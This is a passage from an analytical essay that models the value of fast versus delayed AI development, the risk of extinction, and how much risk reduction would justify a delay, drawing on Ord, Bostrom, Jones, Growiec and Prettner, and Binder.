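In the main example, an attack t years after people switch on the AI causes a loss of (1,000 − t) + λ(50 + t), where λ is the share of past value that the attack cancels. Each good year before the attack reduces the loss by one unit if λ is 0 and by half a unit if λ is 0.5. If λ is 1, the loss is 1,050 whenever the attack comes, because each year of delay saves one unit of future value but adds one unit to the past value cancelled. An analyst who multiplies the value of all of history by a probability of catastrophe, without specifying when it happens, is therefore right only if catastrophes cancel everything that came before them.

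### A choice between fast and slow AI

Now take a different civilisation, which has to choose how quickly to develop AI. Fast AI would give it 60 units of interim value, followed by a 30 per cent risk of extinction. Slow AI would give it 40 units, followed by a 20 per cent risk. If people survive, they get a further F units either way. (If flourishing AI successors would replace them after a catastrophe, F should be only the value that would be missing.)

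If realised value stands, fast AI is worth 60 + 0.7F and slow AI is worth 40 + 0.8F, leaving out past value because it is the same in both. Fast AI produces 20 more units before the danger but 0.1F less from the future, so it is better if F is below 200.

If a catastrophe cancels everything, the past no longer drops out. Let it be worth R. Fast AI is then worth 0.7(R + 60 + F) and slow AI is worth 0.8(R + 40 + F), so fast AI is better only if R + F is below 100. For any cancelled share in between, it is better if

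F < 200 − λ(100 + R)

The next table shows how some of the views discussed so far would change this limit if R is 50. It uses the earlier illustrative figures for achievements, existing things and the shape of history.

| View | Fast AI is better if F is below |
|---|---|
| Realised value stands (λ = 0) | 200 |
| A catastrophe halves the worth of achievements, from 10 units to 5 | 195 |
| Half the overall rise or fall counts in addition to the sum | 167 |
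| Losing existing things costs a further 60 units (K = 60) | 140 |
| A catastrophe cancels 40 per cent of realised value (λ = 0.4) | 140 |
| A catastrophe cancels all realised value (λ = 1) | 50 |

(For the third row, the past, the interim and the remaining future count as three periods of equal length.)

If F is 900, slow AI is better in every row. If F is 10,000, slow AI leads by 980 units when λ is 0 and by 995 when λ is 1, so the argument about past value makes almost no difference. If F is 150, the views give different answers, so the choice depends on which view is right.

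The cancelled share, λ, matters most to a civilisation with a long past and not much future. Suppose R is 1,000 and F is 50. Fast AI is better if realised value stands, but slow AI is better if a catastrophe cancels 14 per cent or more of it. If both options carried the same risk, however, λ could reduce fast AI's advantage but never reverse it.

The cancelled share, λ, accurately represents the simple view that realised value stands and the view that a catastrophe cancels the same fraction of everything good. It misrepresents the other views, even when it gives the same number as they do, as it does for the conservative in the table. Extra past enjoyment increases the loss calculated with λ, but it doesn't increase a conservative's loss or the damage to achievements.

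On a shape view, surviving into a long decline can be worse than extinction, and on the average view, a happier past can make extinction less bad. λ cannot represent either possibility. An analyst can still use λ to check whether a decision is sensitive to past value, but anyone who holds one of these views should calculate directly from that view.

### Bringing progress forward and putting it off

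The example stipulates how much risk each option carries. Ord asks a more general question. Suppose people could bring all progress forward by a short time δt, reaching every later stage of history that much sooner. Let v₀ be the value humanity realises per year now, and vτ the value per year at the end of its history.

Ord divides the future into an opening slice of length δt, worth about v₀δt, and everything after it. Bringing progress forward skips the opening slice. If humanity's end has a fixed date, as it would if the sun burnt out, people also get an extra slice at the end, worth about vτδt. The change in value is then about

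(vτ − v₀)δt

If the end moves forward with everything else, there is no extra slice, and the change is about

−v₀δt

Both results assume that value changes slowly over a period as short as δt. Neither depends on how long humanity lasts, except that a longer history might reach a higher final level.

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) gives the example of a technology that inevitably leads to human extinction soon after its discovery. If progress is advanced by a year, extinction comes a year earlier, and nothing replaces the lost year. The essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. Historians can show that past progress has improved people's lives, but not whether faster progress would bring extinction forward.

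Suppose humanity realises 1 unit of value a year now and will realise 3 units a year just before it ends. Bringing progress forward by a year gains 2 units if the end date is fixed, but loses 1 unit if the end also comes a year earlier. If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected change is 3q − 1, so faster progress is worthwhile only if q is above a third.

Someone who gives less weight to later value could favour faster progress even if it brought the end forward, because good things would also arrive sooner. Forethought's essay describes this as troubling because the argument works only by neglecting the people who lose out at the end.

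Ord's caveat is that bringing progress forward by δt could be good even when all later risks move forward too, if it lets people skip the extinction risk they would have run during that time. If the future is worth 1,000 times v₀ and the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, skipping a year's risk is worth about as much as the lost year. People can skip only the risks they run merely by remaining at the present stage of history. If the danger comes from a step they have yet to take, such as switching on a superintelligent AI, taking that step sooner doesn't let them skip the danger.

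A delay is the same change in reverse. Suppose there is a probability p that AI will kill everyone a certain number of years after people switch it on, and that humanity's end otherwise has a fixed date. A year's delay that makes the AI no safer adds a year at today's level if the AI is going to kill everyone, and replaces a year at the final level with one at today's level if it isn't. The expected change is

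pv₀ − (1 − p)(vτ − v₀) = v₀ − (1 − p)vτ

With p at 20 per cent, this is positive only if life at the end is less than 1.25 times as good as life now. Most people who want to delay AI hope for a much better future than that, so their case depends on the delay making AI safer. They also usually want to delay only AI, while safety research continues. Ord's result doesn't cover this, because it assumes that every kind of progress shifts by the same amount.

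### Growth now and extinction later

Economists have studied a similar choice with models in which AI makes people richer but may kill them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the best length of time to run the AI depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more.

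A simplified case with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. After the planner stops the AI, consumption stays constant for so long that the years before the stop can be ignored. Well-being starts at 5 units a year.

If every 10 per cent rise in consumption adds 0.1 to well-being, running the AI for one more year adds 0.1 but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, an expected loss of a hundredth of the well-being people already have. The planner should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, which happens when well-being reaches 10. That takes 50 years, over which the chance of extinction is 39 per cent. Now suppose that the first year's growth adds about as much as before, but extra consumption can never raise well-being by more than 1 unit in total. The planner should then stop after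 about six years, with a 6 per cent chance of extinction.

Bostrom adds that Jones's planner tolerates far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra possessions do.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept to have transformative AI. In their main case, consumption grows by 30 per cent a year with AI and by 1.75 per cent without it, and the planner discounts future well-being by 3 per cent a year. θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as consumption grows. Well-being can rise without limit if θ is 1 or less, but has a ceiling if θ is greater than 1. They think 1.5 is realistic.

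| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction, in years after an AI takeover | 42 | 196 |
| Highest acceptable probability of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.28% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the last figure as 0.0028 per cent, but the paper's own table and discussion support 0.28.)

Growiec and Prettner's planner can accept certain extinction because the discount rate leaves everything after the year 196 with only about 0.28 per cent of the total weight. With θ at 1.5, losing those years is about as bad as a 0.28 per cent chance of dying at once. Without discounting, the planner would always prefer an endless future to one that ends.

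Growiec and Prettner count all well-being before extinction, so they implicitly set λ to zero. The planner's decision depends on this assumption because, with θ at 1.5, even an endless future with safe AI is only about 0.28 per cent better than one without AI. If extinction cancelled more than that share of the well-being before it, the planner would refuse certain extinction at any date, even a million years from now.

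They also conclude that a more patient planner would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, because the benefits of growth come later. Their figures support this when θ is 1, since lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 per cent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 69 per cent. But when θ is 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28 to 0.22 per cent. If well-being has a ceiling, people will eventually get close to it without AI, and a patient planner doesn't mind waiting.

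The figure of 0.28 per cent also depends on how close well-being already is to its maximum. Growiec and Prettner describe consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, but their results follow only if today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. That looks more like a sum in dollars than a multiple of subsistence, and it puts well-being before AI arrives at 99.5 per cent of its maximum. If the multiple were 50 instead, the same equations would give an acceptable immediate risk of about 8.8 per cent, and certain extinction would be acceptable after about 82 years.

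Their estimates of what people should pay for safety are less sensitive to this. They measure it by "equivalent variation" (abbreviated to EV, but unrelated to expected value), which is the fraction of consumption people in a safe world would have to lose to be exactly as well off as they would be in the risky one with their full consumption. With θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If consumption started at 50 times subsistence, the figure would still be about 75 per cent.

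### Timing for people who are alive today

In his paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view that leaves future generations out of the calculation. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, given that all of them will otherwise die of something else. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation.

He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it now increases life expectancy when

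(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be a third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life now, it would be two-thirds.

This calculation counts only the years ahead. Suppose people have already lived 30 years on average, and that a catastrophe, unlike an ordinary death, cancels those years. With 1,400 years to gain, the limit falls only from 97 to 95 per cent. With 60 years to gain, it falls from 33 to 22 per cent, because the years already lived are a large part of what people could lose.

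Nobody should read the 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. If 97 people in a hundred were certain to die and the other three would live for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but very few people would call that an improvement. Bostrom's later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which makes their conclusions more cautious.

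They also let people wait while AI becomes safer. Let m₀ be the annual risk of death before superintelligence, 1 in 40, and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If people launch after t years, when the risk of catastrophe is P(t), their expected remaining years are

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the life people can expect while they wait, which counts whether or not the launch succeeds. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the years that follow. The next table lists some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assuming safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

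| Risk if people launch now | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting, and life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch now |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

Discounting makes people more patient here because it reduces the value of the centuries they hope to gain but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. An early launch makes more sense when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because people don't need to wait long.

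In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that researchers will make the fastest progress on safety once they have a nearly finished system to test. He therefore favours getting to that point quickly and then pausing, often for a few months or years, before using the system widely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also warns in *Import AI 445* (2026) that slowing down at the very end like this is risky, though he says it might make sense.

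The best date to launch superintelligence varies from person to person. People who are old, ill or very poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier date. Medical advances made without superintelligence would favour a later launch, because people could wait more safely.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that his analysis supports any particular policy and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Calculations for a short delay show that leaving out those interests has an enormous effect on the answer.

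### What a delay of a year or two would have to achieve

Proposals to delay superintelligence vary widely in length. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it would almost certainly kill everyone, have proposed a global ban with no time limit. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an extra year or two.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if people launch now. On Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5 per cent of people alive today would die during a year's delay. To make up for this, the delay would have to raise the chance of a successful launch by about the same proportion, from 80 per cent to 82, which means cutting the risk by about 2 percentage points.

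Someone who counts all future lives equally needs a much smaller fall in risk to justify a delay. Suppose humanity's history has a fixed end 1,000 years from now, and each year is worth half a unit before superintelligence and one unit after it. By the earlier formula, a year's delay changes expected value by 0.5 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.3 units. A fall in risk of 0.03 percentage points is enough to make up for this loss, because a successful launch secures almost 1,000 units. Waiting also exposes people to other causes of extinction, such as an engineered pandemic, so the table includes a version that adds a 0.1 per cent annual risk from those causes.

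| Whose future counts | Further assumptions | Fall in risk that repays 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | No discounting | 2.0 points | 4.0 points |
| People alive today | 3% discounting | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| People alive today | 3% discounting, and life twice as good afterwards | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Everyone for 1,000 years | No other extinction risk | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Everyone for 1,000 years | Other extinction risk of 0.1% a year | 0.11 | 0.22 |

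If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 18 after one year and to 16.2 after two. For people alive today who don't discount the future, a one-year delay is just about worthwhile, but a two-year delay falls slightly short. With 3 per cent discounting, both delays are worthwhile unless life after the launch would also be much better. For someone who counts the whole thousand years, both are easily worthwhile on either assumption about other risks.

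The answer for existing people also depends on the starting risk. If it is 50 per cent, a year's delay has to reduce it by only 1.2 percentage points to make up for the deaths during that year, because the people who die would have had only an even chance of surviving a launch today. If the starting risk is below about 2.4 per cent, even eliminating it wouldn't make up for those deaths, provided nobody discounts the future.

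Whether a catastrophe cancels past value hardly affects these results, and it matters far less than whether future people count. For existing people who have lived 30 years on average, cancelling past value would change the fall in risk needed to justify a year's delay from about 1.95 percentage points to 1.91. For a civilisation with 50 units of realised value, with the next thousand years also counted, the required fall would change from 0.03 points to 0.04.

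These figures assume that a delay does what its supporters intend. Bostrom lists many ways it might not. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Better chips could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ended, or a temporary ban could become permanent. If a year's pause had a one-in-four chance of raising the risk by 3 points, it would have to lower the risk by about 3.6 points in the other cases to achieve the average fall of 2 points that existing people need.

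The length of a delay affects who can bring it about. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the present lead at only a few months, so a delay of a year or two would need competitors to cooperate or governments to intervene, and would therefore carry more of the dangers he lists.

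Developers who care mainly about their own survival also have a reason to launch earlier than humanity as a whole should want. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of using AI against the other risks people face while they wait, and finds that even humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Selfish developers should accept more, since without AI they will die fairly soon whether or not humanity survives. Binder therefore warns that spreading better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer who was waiting only because launching was too dangerous might then launch sooner, at a risk acceptable to the developer but still too high for everyone else.
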